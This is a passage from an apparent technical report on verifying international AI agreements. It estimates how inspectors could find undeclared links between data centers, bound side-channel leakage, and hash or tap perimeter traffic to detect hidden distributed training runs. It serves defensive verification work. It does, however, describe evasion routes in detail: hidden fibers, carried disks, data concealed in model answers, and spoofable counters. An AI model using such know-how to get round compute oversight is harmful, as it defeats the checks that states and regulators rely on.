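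The counting is a large job. Suppose each of 50,000 accelerators has one network link, and the operator has built three layers of switches with enough capacity for every accelerator to send at full speed. The site would then have about 150,000 links and up to 300,000 transceivers. The declared link in the specimen entry needs two transceivers at each end.

Last, inspectors compare the building with its plans. Harack and colleagues say that well-established methods can show that a building follows its design and that its hardware and connections are what the operator claims. Inspectors would measure rooms and walls, look for spaces that the drawings omit, such as a second cable room, and check that every shaft leads where it should.

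Comparing the site with its drawings works much better if inspectors watched the construction, because finished walls hide their contents and the operator supplied the drawings. MIRI also expects hardware inspections to be easier for standard, portable parts such as servers than for the structure of a building. For a data center that predates the agreement, this comparison is probably the weakest part of the on-site search.

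### How many checks are enough

With 300,000 transceivers, inspectors can only check a sample. The formula given earlier for traffic samples applies here too, with p now the undeclared share of the items and n the number of random checks:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of the items are undeclared, a single check misses with probability 0.98. All 149 checks in a sample miss with probability 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%, so 149 checks give 95% confidence of finding at least one undeclared item. The number of checks is the same for a site with 30,000 items as for one with 300,000.

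The formula overstates the number of checks needed to find rare items. If one fiber in 1,000 is hidden, p = 0.1% and the formula gives 2,995 checks, about three times the number of fibers, because it assumes inspectors may pick the same fiber more than once. If they never repeat a fiber, the probability of finding the hidden one after n checks is n/1,000, so they need 950 checks for a 95% chance.

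| Undeclared items | Checks for 95% confidence, without repeats |
|---|---|
| 2% of a very large number | 149 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 138 |
| 2 of 1,000 | 777 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 950 |

A link normally uses a pair of strands, so the third row may be more realistic. Even in that case, inspectors would have to check more than three quarters of the fibers.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognize an undeclared item whenever they look at it. If they recognize it only half the time, the figure in the first row rises from 149 to 299.

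Sampling is normal practice when a contractor hands over a new fiber network. Under the terms for a campus network at UP Mindanao, a university in the Philippines, the owner retests a random 5% of the links. If more than 2% of those results differ from the contractor's, the contractor must test every link again. Sampling is a sensible way to catch poor workmanship, which tends to affect many links, but a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of finding one hidden fiber among 1,000.

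Sampling transceivers to find a hidden link is even less promising. If two of the 300,000 transceivers belong to such a link, checking 149 at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding at least one of them.

Inspectors therefore have to trace every cable entry, but they can sample the equipment inside. Tracing all the entries is practical because there are far fewer of them than machines. If each strand takes five minutes to trace, two teams can trace 1,000 strands in about 42 hours. It could take much longer if the building has several large cables, or if carriers' staff have to open their panels first.

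Inspecting a sample of the machines inside the perimeter is better suited to finding alterations that an operator would need to make in many of them. MIRI considers destructively inspecting ten racks, which at about $4 million a rack would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. Inspecting ten racks gives a 95% chance of finding an alteration only if at least 26% of all racks contain it. If 1% do, the chance is less than 10%.

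### Evidence away from the site

A link between two towns also leaves evidence outside the data center. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods partly by whether they need the inspected state's consent. That distinction is useful here because anyone can study satellite images and public filings, but seeing a carrier's customer files requires the carrier's cooperation or an order from its government.

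Carriers' files are probably the best of these sources. Inspectors can ask every carrier with cable near the site for a list of the fibers and circuits that end there, then look for any that the operator did not declare. This would find most leased links but miss any cable that the operator owns. It could also miss a lease in another company's name unless inspectors ask by address instead of by customer. The method is much weaker between rival states. If the operator is a government acting together with its domestic companies, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes, the carrier's files are not independent evidence.

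Public records can reveal much about where cables run. In *InterTubes*, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) mapped the long-distance fiber network of the United States without privileged access. They started with nine providers whose maps showed exact routes, and checked these against public documents such as right-of-way filings, environmental impact statements and lease agreements. Then they added 11 providers whose maps gave only the end points of each link, drew each link along the nearest road or railway, and searched for documents that would confirm or correct the route.

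Some of this work was simple. A web search for "los angeles to san francisco fiber iru at&t sprint" turned up a government filing showing that AT&T and Sprint shared that route with three other companies. In Florida, the cable company Cox had published a map showing a link between Gainesville and Ocala, and a lease agreement showed that Cox was using Level 3's fiber there.

The finished map has 273 cities, 2,411 links and 542 conduits, an average of more than four links per conduit. Durairajan and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete, and they left out most of the detail within cities, where a cable's last few kilometers to a data center would often lie. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* reports that the exact path was unknown for only 31 links, about 6% of the total, but that these made up 33% of the mileage.

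Inspectors can use such a map to see where an operator could get a link cheaply. It won't show who has lit which strands. The method should work in other countries if similar documents exist, but a state that publishes little about its infrastructure would be much harder to map.

Governments also have reasons to publish less. In 2003, Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, mapped American industries and the fiber network connecting them. All the information came from public websites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*. A WNYC Studios broadcast repeated the description "terrorist treasure map" and asked whether the work should be public. An AI agreement could partly avoid this problem by giving inspectors confidential access to unpublished records.

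Digging permits can show inspectors a new route before it is in use. Federal agencies in the United States have 270 days to grant or deny a complete application to lay a cable across their land, according to the Compute Law Blog, so a dated application may exist months before construction. But most new links probably need no digging. An operator can lease dark fiber, which is already installed, and Durairajan and colleagues found that providers installing their own fiber usually pull it through existing conduits because that is much cheaper.

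Purchases of optical equipment help reveal undeclared links mainly when the route is long. The four transceivers for an 80-kilometer link are hard to notice among the hundreds of thousands that a large data center buys. A 1,000-kilometer route is easier to detect because it needs about a dozen amplifier huts, each with equipment, electricity and someone to maintain it.

Satellite and aerial images can show a trench while it is open, and often for some time afterward as a strip of disturbed ground. Amplifier huts remain visible, but they are small and look like any other telecommunications hut, and an operator can rent space in one that has stood for decades. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classifies satellite images and open sources as supplements that are less robust than its main verification methods.

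Those main methods include whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers and scattered chips as a separate task from checking known sites, and all three methods can contribute to both. They seem well suited to finding undeclared links because people have to pull the cable, splice it, and configure and repair the equipment, and some of them may work for contractors. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about the link and how loyal they are. Two technicians could install a short link, but a route with a dozen huts would involve many more people.

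Internet route measurements are the least useful source. The standard tool, traceroute, sends packets that expire after one step, two steps and so on. The router where each packet expires normally sends back an error message, which reveals its address. Durairajan and colleagues laid the results of large traceroute campaigns over their map to estimate which conduits carried the most public traffic. A private link between two data centers carries no traceroute packets, so results that show no private link are no evidence that none exists. Even on public routes, traceroute shows only the routers, not the cables between them.

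### Radio, light beams and satellites

Links can also be wireless. Commercial point-to-point radio can carry several gigabits per second over a few kilometers, and often hundreds of megabits over tens of kilometers. Such links are far too slow for an ordinary split run of the 671-billion-parameter model, but the illustrative sparse run needed only 147 megabits per second.

Fast radio links need a clear line of sight, so inspectors would look first at roofs, masts and nearby towers. Registers can help them interpret what they see. *cISP* (2018), a proposal for an internet provider whose signals travel at close to the speed of light, cites the FCC's databases of radio licenses and antenna structures, but these would not include a transmitter whose owner never applied.

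Receivers around the site can also detect radio signals, but only during a transmission. In the earlier example with 100 local steps, the sites exchanged updates about every 17 minutes and could be silent most of the time in between. A sweep of a few minutes could easily miss an exchange. Inspectors would do better to leave receivers in place for days, including while the accelerators are busy.

Laser beams through the air can carry gigabits per second too, and radio receivers don't detect them. The beam is so narrow that a light sensor would have to be almost in its path to detect it. Inspectors therefore have to find the terminal, which needs a window or a place outdoors with a clear view of the other end.

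Fog and heavy rain interrupt such beams but might not stop a training run. In Reddy's small simulated task, the final error rose by about 2.4% when short outages blocked 10% of the exchanges. When outages blocked 21 to 25%, it rose by about 7% if they were short and 16% if they were long.

Satellite dishes need an open view of the sky and are fairly easy to see. A consumer dish typically sends only tens of megabits per second. That would have been enough for a participant in Covenant-72B, who sent about 13 megabits per second on average, but not for a site in the 671-billion-parameter illustration. A roof with many dishes would attract attention. The satellite company knows roughly where each dish is and how much data it moves, so its records are better evidence than anything inspectors could measure from the ground. As with carriers, this depends on the company being independent of the operator.

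### Carried disks

An operator could also move data without any link. A full update for the 671-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per value, is 1.34 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. If each of two sites sends the other one such disk a day, the average rate is only

1.34 × 10¹² × 8 / 86,400 ≈ 124 million bits per second

in each direction, or 124 megabits per second. With 4-bit values the update shrinks to 336 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

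The difficulty for the operator is the delay between synchronizations. With ten-second steps and one exchange a day, each site would train alone for 8,640 steps at a time. Reddy tested intervals of 8 and 50 steps, and Covenant-72B used 30. The original DiLoCo experiments in 2023 mostly used 500, on small models. One exchange a day is 17 times less frequent than one every 500 steps, and 173 times less frequent than one every 50.

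This does not prove that such a run would fail. Rahman's formula, which puts the loss at about 9% for a 250-billion-parameter model with 50 local steps, gives about 21% for 8,640 steps. But 8,640 is far outside the range of the experiments behind the formula, which also leaves out the separate loss from averaging copies that have learned from different data. A 100-day run would also synchronize only 100 times. The result would probably be much worse than an ordinary run on the same chips, though possibly still better than using one site alone.

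More frequent deliveries would reduce the loss but make the traffic easier to notice. An exchange every two hours means 720 local steps, close to what the original experiments used. It also means 12 deliveries a day in each direction between the same two places.

Carried disks suit some other kinds of work better. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a site with 1,000 accelerators returned its attempts at 64 megabits per second, or about 690 gigabytes a day. One copy of the model at 1 byte per weight is 671 gigabytes. Both fit on a disk, although the attempts would come from a model that was at least a day old. A day's delay hardly matters when producing synthetic training data, because the answers go into a later run. A site with no links at all could therefore contribute to training elsewhere, so inspectors need some control over storage devices at the doors as well as a list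 of cables. An air-gapped site like the one Harack and colleagues describe would also have legitimate deliveries, so inspectors would have to record each disk that enters or leaves.

### Leaks through walls, pipes and power lines

Data can also leave a room through a *side channel*, a path that nobody built for communication. MIRI's survey from May 2026 covers radio emissions from computer parts, sound in air and solid materials, electrical signals in power cables, and both sound and electrical signals in cooling water. It assumes that the operator has the resources of a state and may have hidden special hardware inside its servers. Published demonstrations range from a few bits per second to more than 10 megabits per second, depending on the material, the distance and the equipment.

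The survey proposes tolerating leaks of a few kilobits per second instead of trying to stop every leak, which makes the defenses much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 1 byte each would take more than three years. The sparse run of the 671-billion-parameter model needs an update of about 147 gigabits every 1,000 seconds, and sending just one at that speed would take about 340 days.

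Small leaks could add up across a large site. In MIRI's example, each perimeter encloses eight racks holding a total of 576 accelerators. A site with 50,000 accelerators would have about 87 of these groups, and if each leaked 5 kilobits per second, the total would be about 435 kilobits per second. That is still less than 1/300 of the bandwidth the sparse run requires. Most side channels also have a short range, so an operator would need a nearby receiver and an ordinary link from it to the other site. Inspectors could find that link by the methods above.

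This tolerance is harder to accept for rules about using models. At 4 bytes per token, a leak of 5 kilobits per second can carry about 156 tokens per second, or 13 million a day. MIRI calls such rates borderline useless for secretly running a model across separate groups of machines, particularly if inspectors also have the machines' memory erased regularly. But a leak of this size could still carry a lot of finished answers, because text takes up so little space.

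The physical argument rests on a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B·log₂(1 + S/N).

Here C is the highest possible data rate, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Inspectors can lower C by weakening the signal with metal enclosures and filters, or by adding noise. To limit a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second, they have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI reports that some existing shielded enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion. But racks of AI chips need openings for air, power and fiber, which make good shielding harder.

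Sensors and unannounced inspections add to this. The operator in MIRI's scenario wants to cheat unnoticed, but a stronger signal, which carries more data, is also more likely to be discovered. One detection is enough to defeat the operator, unlike in ordinary computer security, where the defender can lose through a single mistake.

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For 50,000 accelerators, that comes to between $3 million and $13 million. Guards and inspections are extra and, according to the survey, will probably cost more than the enclosures.

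These preliminary numbers rest on three weeks of desk research, and nobody has yet built or attacked the proposed design. MIRI describes the cost estimate as work in progress and had particular trouble finding bulk prices for power filters. It is also unsure whether even destructive inspections would favor the inspectors over an operator who had altered components in the factory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* nevertheless cites the survey to support its own reliance on air gaps and physical monitoring. The survey recommends that states build a prototype and have experts try to defeat it before they trust the design.

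The conclusion is fairly robust for a training run split between distant sites, because even if the real leakage were 100 times the estimated 435 kilobits per second, it would be less than a third of what the sparse run needs. An undeclared fiber could carry thousands of times more than the run needs, so inspectors with limited time should spend most of it on the cable entries.

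## Measuring traffic where it crosses the perimeter

Once inspectors know where the links are, they can measure what crosses them. Their options range from limiting a link's speed to reading everything sent over it. The more inspectors learn from a method, the more secrecy the operator usually loses. Every method also depends on the search for undeclared links because, as MIRI points out, taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication.

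| Method | What inspectors learn | What the operator gives away | What encryption hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on capacity | The most that could have crossed | Spare capacity, but almost no information | Nothing |
| Byte counter | How much crossed in each period | Roughly how busy the link is | Nothing |
| Timing and endpoints | When data moved, and between which addresses | Customers, partners and work patterns | Often the true endpoints |
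| Hashes of all content | Whether data produced later is what really crossed | Very little until inspectors ask for the originals | The originals, unless the operator keeps the keys |
| Full content | Everything | Everything, including model weights | The content, unless the operator hands over the keys |

### Caps and counters

A cap is a device or program that won't pass data faster than an agreed rate. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two servers with two GPUs each, joined by a 100-gigabit link. They concluded that a cap of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second would keep their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Serving text stayed far below that rate, and generating images came close to it, at about 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded it, so they suggest allowing rare bursts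 or sending the weights through a server that inspectors trust to check them first.

A cap on a whole building would have to be much higher, because it must leave room for customer traffic. By an estimate explained below, 200,000 accelerators serving text send about 600 gigabits per second. That is more than 200 times what the 671-billion-parameter run needs with 100 local steps and 4-bit values. Caps make more sense around small islands, or on a link between two data centers where the operator can say how much it needs for backups and other routine transfers.

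Every 15 seconds, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor read the servers' own counters, which record how many bytes have passed. One alarm went off if the rate exceeded 1 megabyte per second, and another if the total exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the second alarm more reliable, because a rate alarm can miss a burst between two readings, but the burst still adds to the total. An hourly total would easily show the 336-gigabyte updates in the earlier example. Inspectors would need the more frequent readings to see whether the data came in bursts or as a steady stream.

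The monitor ran on machines that the operator would control, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version trivially spoofable. Inspectors would need their own counter, connected to their own tap.

### Timing and endpoints

Data crosses a network in packets, and each packet begins with headers that give its sender, destination and place in the stream. If inspectors record the headers and the time of each packet, they can see which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much.

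Stock exchanges already keep records like this. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the German exchange Deutsche Börse used 60 tap devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. This resembles an inspection because some traders have reasons to hide what they did, and regulators want a complete record.

Inspectors can read the addresses on ordinary web traffic even when it is encrypted. But operators often connect their own sites through an encrypted tunnel, which wraps each packet inside another one, so inspectors see only the addresses of the tunnel's two ends. Some equipment encrypts everything on a link, including the headers that contain the addresses. Hidden addresses are a bigger problem on a connection to a carrier's network, where thousands of destinations share one cable, than on a direct fiber between two data centers,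 because inspectors who have tested the fiber already know where it goes.

A rival could also use these records to learn who the operator's customers are and when they are busy. Inspectors could reduce the harm by recording only whether an address belongs to another data center, a carrier or a customer, though the operator would then have to supply a list that the inspectors can check.

### Hashes and full content

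The tap records hashes of the data, and the operator keeps the original. Inspectors learn almost nothing from a hash by itself, but the operator can't later swap the data for something else without a mismatch. Inspectors can therefore ask months later to have some of it checked.

The hash has to be long enough that two different packets almost never share one. If there are N possible hashes, the first accidental match comes after about √(πN/2) packets on average. A 400-gigabit link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets per second, according to *Network Traffic Hashing*, a report on laboratory tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design. At that rate, the first match comes after about nine seconds with 64-bit hashes (N = 2⁶⁴) and about 1,200 years with 128-bit hashes.

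Short messages create a problem for the operator, because inspectors could work out their contents from the hashes. A packet containing a single token in a standard wrapper has only about 200,000 possible contents, so inspectors could hash them all and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could work out sequences of up to about seven plausible tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together. Training updates should be safe from such guessing because they consist of billions of unpredictable numbers.

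The operator has to store a lot of data. For 100,000 accelerators serving text at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic would be at most 1,260 petabytes, which would fit on hard disks costing about €22.5 million. If the tap hashes every packet separately, inspectors need another 200 petabytes for the hashes. Hashing 100 packets together reduces this to 2 petabytes.

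Encryption doesn't prevent this as long as the operator keeps the keys. The tap hashes the encrypted data, and the operator later supplies that data and the keys. The exception is hardware that hides the keys even from its owner. Cankaya sees no easy way to recover such keys afterward, but says most AI clusters don't yet encrypt their internal links (*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, research note, April 2026).

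*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that sealed computers inside the operator's data center examine the full content of selected samples and release only a verdict. Giving inspectors a full copy of the traffic would be simpler, but on a training link the copy would contain the model. A company seems unlikely to accept that, let alone a rival state.

### How much external traffic there is

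Cankaya's note estimates the traffic from a unit of 32 servers with 256 GPUs in total. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its servers can read about 73,700 tokens of prompts per second, or write about 14,800 tokens of answers. Cankaya assigns 6 servers to reading and 26 to writing, so the unit writes about 385,000 tokens per second. With its packaging, the word "Hello" comes to 228 characters, which Cankaya rounds up to 250 bytes. The unit therefore sends

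385,000 × 250 × 8 ≈ 0.77 billion bits per second,

or 0.77 gigabits. A data center with 200,000 accelerators contains about 780 such units and sends about 600 gigabits per second. Incoming prompts add only about 2%.

This is close to Cankaya and colleagues' figure of 640 gigabits per second, but the two figures aren't independent because they rest on nearly the same assumptions. Without the packaging, at 4 bytes per token, the whole data center would need only about 10 gigabits per second. In Cankaya and colleagues' tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model produces in unpackaged text, which would be roughly five times as much as the packaged text.

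The estimate also leaves out backups, software updates and everything else that a data center exchanges with the world. Cankaya had no data on that traffic, so the cost estimate allows for 100 times as much, or 60 terabits per second. Handling it would take about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) at $5,000 each, and 300 transceivers at $450 each:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

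That is about 0.01% of Epoch AI's $9.3 billion estimate for Colossus 1, a data center of this size built by xAI.

The figure covers only parts, not guards, tamper-proof enclosures, installation or spares. A tap also has to handle the full speed of its link, even if the link is usually half empty. Still, even a cost ten times higher wouldn't be a serious objection.

### Passive and active taps

A passive tap is an optical splitter. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer melts two glass fibers together so that part of the light crosses from one to the other. It needs no power and adds practically no delay, but it does weaken the signal. If it diverts 10% of the light, the link loses

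−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 decibels,

about as much as in 2.3 kilometers of ordinary long-distance fiber. That is little on an 80-kilometer link designed with a margin, but many short links inside data centers have little light to spare. Citing measurements from Meta's network, Cankaya expects that half a decibel would noticeably raise the failure rate across a large site. Diverting 5% halves the loss, but it also halves the light that reaches the inspectors' receiver.

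An active tap receives the data and sends it out again, so it can change the traffic on the way, for example by removing hidden signals. It also adds delay, and if the tap fails, the link goes down. At Cankaya's price of $2 per million tokens, an operator earns about $2 million an hour from 200,000 accelerators generating tokens at the rate above. An hour without the connection would cost the operator more than all the tap hardware, so redundant taps are probably worth paying for.

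Splitters don't work on copper, because a tap on copper has to receive the electrical signal and resend it. This problem arises mainly inside racks, since copper can carry very fast signals only a few meters.

### The gateway, step by step

An operator could try to hide data in traffic that looks normal. Hashing would preserve that data, but inspectors might not recognize it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed an active tap, the "Secure Gateway Device", that removes most of the places where an operator could hide data.

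1. *Interception.* All traffic between the accelerators and the outside world passes through the gateway. The gateway sits just behind the equipment that decrypts incoming data, so it normally handles readable packets. In practice, a large site would use many gateways, perhaps one per pod.
2. *Cleaning the headers.* Some header fields can hold almost any value without affecting delivery, so they could carry a message. The gateway sets fields that serve no purpose to zero and replaces the others with random numbers. It keeps about 200 bytes of notes on each connection so that it can translate the replies back.
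3. *Re-timing.* The gaps between packets could carry a message too. The gateway holds packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and sends them out on a fixed schedule.
4. *Hashing.* A processor hashes the contents of an agreed number of packets, without the headers, and sends only the hash to the inspectors. Both sides note when it arrives.
5. *Later challenge.* Inspectors choose a hash. The operator looks up which prompts and answers belong to it and gives them to a sealed verification facility, which checks that they produce the same hash. The facility then runs the model again to see whether those prompts really lead to those answers.

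If one side chose the random numbers in step 2, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore has a device that picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other side's number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. A side can't control the result as long as the other side's number is random.

The number of packets per hash affects how much work the last step takes. With one hash per packet, inspectors can check a few words at a time but have to store an enormous number of hashes, whereas if a single hash covered a month of traffic, they would have to recompute a month of work to check it.

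According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an operator fails a challenge outright if it can't produce data that matches the hash. If the data matches but running the model gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. The working paper leaves the investigation that follows to the two governments.

Cankaya writes in the note that traffic at the edge of the building is often already readable, while Cankaya and colleagues assume that it arrives there encrypted. Assuming encryption seems safer for inspectors. Under that assumption, the operator's routers and decryption equipment sit between the gateway and the outer wall, so inspectors have to make sure that no cable runs from the accelerators to that equipment without passing through the gateway.

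The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Their wording can vary slightly for innocent reasons, so in the worst case they could carry about 40 megabits per second of hidden data. The proposed remedy is deterministic replay. The operator logs details such as the software version, chip type and number of requests processed together, so that a second run reproduces the answers exactly and any other variation stands out. Even without this remedy, 40 megabits per second is less than a third of what the illustrative sparse run needs. The worst case also requires all 200,000 accelerators to be serving text, which leaves none for training.

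The gateway doesn't limit hidden data entering the site. This is less serious for a training run split across sites, because a site contributes nothing to the run unless its results get out.

### Watching the other side's equipment

The operator has to let the inspectors' hash processor handle its customers' data, and the inspectors have to rely on equipment inside the operator's building. Neither side can rule out a hidden function in the other's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

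Cankaya and colleagues use splitters to avoid this problem. A splitter on the hash processor's output gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator already has the original data, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

The hash processor could still leak secrets through the exact timing or brightness of its signal. The operator therefore places its own device after the processor to receive the hashes and send them on at fixed times. That device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter after it gives the inspectors a copy to compare with what their processor sent.

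With this arrangement, each side relies only on its own chips and on pieces of glass that both can examine under a microscope. The arrangement doesn't settle what happens when the two sides' results differ. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists a secure alarm channel for that case as an open question, along with how to install and power the taps.

### Links that carry training

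These designs assume that customers are using a model, which produces much less traffic than training. Cankaya estimates that 50,000 accelerators serving text send about 150 gigabits per second. In the earlier example, a site of the same size that synchronizes after every training step sends about 1.8 terabits per second, twelve times as much.

Training also tolerates less delay. Light travels about 2,000 kilometers through fiber in 10 milliseconds, so a gateway that holds packets for that long has the same effect as moving the two sites 2,000 kilometers farther apart. One such delay would hardly matter in a 10-second step, but a step can involve many exchanges that must happen in sequence, especially if successive layers of the model are at different sites. Cankaya therefore prefers passive taps for training traffic, although they cannot clean or re-time it.

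Recording everything on a link between two sites still looks affordable. The 1.8 terabits in each direction are only 6% of the traffic in Cankaya's $885,000 estimate. Storing the originals is expensive but possible. Over 100 days, the 671-billion-parameter run with an exchange after every step sends about 1,160 petabytes each way, which would require about €21 million of disks at the price above. With 100 local steps and 4-bit values, it sends only about 3 petabytes each way, which would require about €50,000 of disks. Recording is infeasible mainly for links inside a data center, where a single 256-GPU unit may exchange around 200 terabits per second with its neighbors.

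Checking the recorded data is harder. To confirm that an update came from the declared training, inspectors have to repeat the computation that produced it. Suppose a site has 50,000 accelerators and the inspectors' sealed facility has 500 of the same kind. The facility would need about 17 minutes to repeat one 10-second step, and about 28 hours to repeat an update that combines 100 local steps. Low-communication training therefore gives inspectors far less data to record but more work for each update they check. The operator could reduce that work by also recording hashes of its weights between exchanges, so that inspectors could repeat a single step.

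For the busiest links, Cankaya proposes the random sampling described earlier, using an optical switch that connects one tapped fiber at a time to a recorder. Cankaya expects equipment that samples 0.01% of the traffic to cost about $25,000 for a unit of 256 GPUs, or 0.2% of the unit's price. The operator labels each transfer with the job, training step and part of the model it belongs to, so that inspectors know which computation to repeat.

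Cankaya worked this out for links between units in the same building, not for long-distance links. Between two data centers there are fewer fibers to choose from, but inspectors also have to choose the right moments. If the sites exchange data for one minute in every 17, a random moment has about a 6% chance of falling within an exchange, and inspectors need 49 moments for a 95% chance of recording part of one. A byte counter on the same link would record the first exchange. It seems best to run the counters continuously and use the samples to check their readings.

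### Where to put the tap

Cankaya's note places the tap at the edge of the data center, on the few fibers that leave the building. Inspectors can tap there either before or after the operator's long-distance optical terminal. Between the operator's router and the terminal, each data stream usually has its own short fiber and uses a standard signal that ordinary receivers can read. On the outgoing cable after the terminal, many wavelengths share one fiber, and reading the signals may require special receivers that match the operator's equipment.

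Inspectors would therefore find it easier to hash traffic on the router side, but the operator could connect something else to the terminal, beyond the tap. A splitter on the outgoing fiber, with a simple instrument that counts wavelengths, would guard against this. The instrument can reveal an extra wavelength without reading any data. It should show two wavelengths for the link in the specimen declaration.

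An amplifier hut is a worse place to read traffic because the signals there are in their long-distance form and generally encrypted, and the cable may also carry other companies' data. A tap could still measure the light and count the wavelengths in the operator's fiber. If a wavelength appeared between one hut and the next, inspectors would know that someone had joined the cable along the way. But every hut along the route would need protection against tampering, which seems worthwhile only if inspectors can't enter the building at one end or have drawn a joint perimeter that includes the route.

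The site's operator doesn't run the carrier's exchange, which is an advantage for inspectors. Carriers also have experience with this kind of equipment, because many are legally required to be able to intercept calls and data for the police. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that roughly 100 American service providers use one company's passive probes. At an exchange, inspectors could count the traffic on a rented wavelength without visiting the data center. They would miss traffic on fiber that runs directly between sites, which an operator would probably use for a large training link. The evidence is also weaker between rival states, as it is with carriers' files.

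The building is the best place for the main tap because all declared links have to pass through it. Taps at huts and exchanges can confirm some of the main tap's measurements but can't replace it.

### What prototypes have shown

Amodo Design tested how fast ordinary equipment can hash traffic on a 400-gigabit link. Its engineers sent packets from one machine to a 32-core server, which hashed each packet as it arrived. The server kept up with the link's full speed when packets were 1,500 bytes or more. With packets of 512 bytes or less, it fell behind with every method it used.

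Training traffic usually travels in large packets, which suits such a server. Customer traffic is harder for it to handle, since a packet with one wrapped token is only about 250 bytes long.

The two fastest hashing methods in the test, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key, and neither is designed to stop someone who knows the key from constructing different data with the same hash. In the gateway, the operator also has to compute the hashes, so it would need the key. An ordinary cryptographic hash avoids this problem, but the one Amodo Design tested, BLAKE3, kept up only with the largest packets, of 9,000 bytes.

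The engineers also tried a programmable network card, which would take up much less space than a server. It reached only about 162 gigabits per second because each packet had to pass through its memory twice. Amodo Design concludes that servers work but are too bulky for a plan that covers 10,000 links or more, which will probably need FPGAs or custom chips. A link between two data centers needs far fewer servers, and the 1.8-terabit example would take five in each direction.

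The FPGA in Cankaya's cost estimate should, in theory, be fast enough. Published designs suggest that hashing and reading headers at 400 gigabits per second would use less than a quarter of a mid-range chip. Amodo Design plans to build such a device but had not tested one when it published these results.

Other parts of the gateway are at different stages of development. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable network switch to build a device that cleans headers at 100 gigabits per second. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, nobody has yet built one from fixed FPGA circuits, which would be harder to tamper with. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second and have not yet built the hardware. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

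Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention a physical tap prototype that Ulyssean built in 2025, but they report no measurements from it.

None of these tests included an operator trying to defeat the tap. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes a progress review by Amodo Design. Amodo found good progress on the algorithms but rated both physical security and ways to prove a tap is correctly installed as "not on track". Attempts to break the recomputation step had not started.

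## Telling a distributed run from ordinary traffic

Once counters and taps are running at the perimeter, inspectors know how much data crossed each link and when. They still have to decide whether it came from a training run or from ordinary business. Operators usually encrypt what they send between sites, so inspectors have to rely mostly on the pattern of the traffic.

### Six signs and their lawful counterparts

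A run that splits its data between sites tends to produce six signs. Each one also has lawful causes.

| Sign | Why training produces it | Lawful traffic that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Large volume | An exchange involves a value for every parameter | Backups, dataset copies, model loading |
| Similar flow in both directions | Sites that share the work equally swap updates of equal size | Storage sites that copy each other's new files |
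| Regular bursts | Sites exchange after a set number of steps | Scheduled backups |
| Long duration | A large run lasts weeks or months | Continuous database copying |
| Fixed partners | The same sites usually hold the copies throughout the run | A permanent backup site |
| Bursts in step with power use | Accelerators draw less power while they wait for data | Model loading, or results leaving at the end of a batch job |

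High traffic volume is weak evidence of a distributed run by itself. *Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023) describes a Google service that copies data around the world at all hours. It moves about 14 terabytes per second across the whole company, according to a Google employee quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024). That is 112 terabits per second, roughly a hundred times what each site sends in an ordinary split run of the 671-billion-parameter model. Any one link carries much less, but a terabit per second between two Google sites wouldn't be suspicious on its own.

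The direction of traffic is a better clue, because backups, dataset copies and model loading mostly flow one way, while two sites that train together as equals send each other about the same amount of data. Some newer lawful traffic is harder to classify. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes reading long prompts in one data center and writing the answers in another. The first would send the second its "KV cache", the working memory that the model builds up while reading, which is much larger than the prompt. These transfers would run between AI clusters, sometimes over dedicated lines, and could continue for months. But they should rise and fall with customer demand and flow mainly toward the site that writes the answers.

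Training traffic is unusually regular. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) explains that training sends large flows of equal size at fixed intervals over the same paths. Its simulator could therefore skip the stretches in which nothing new happened. This made it 120 times faster on one type of model, with an average error of 1% in the time each transfer took.

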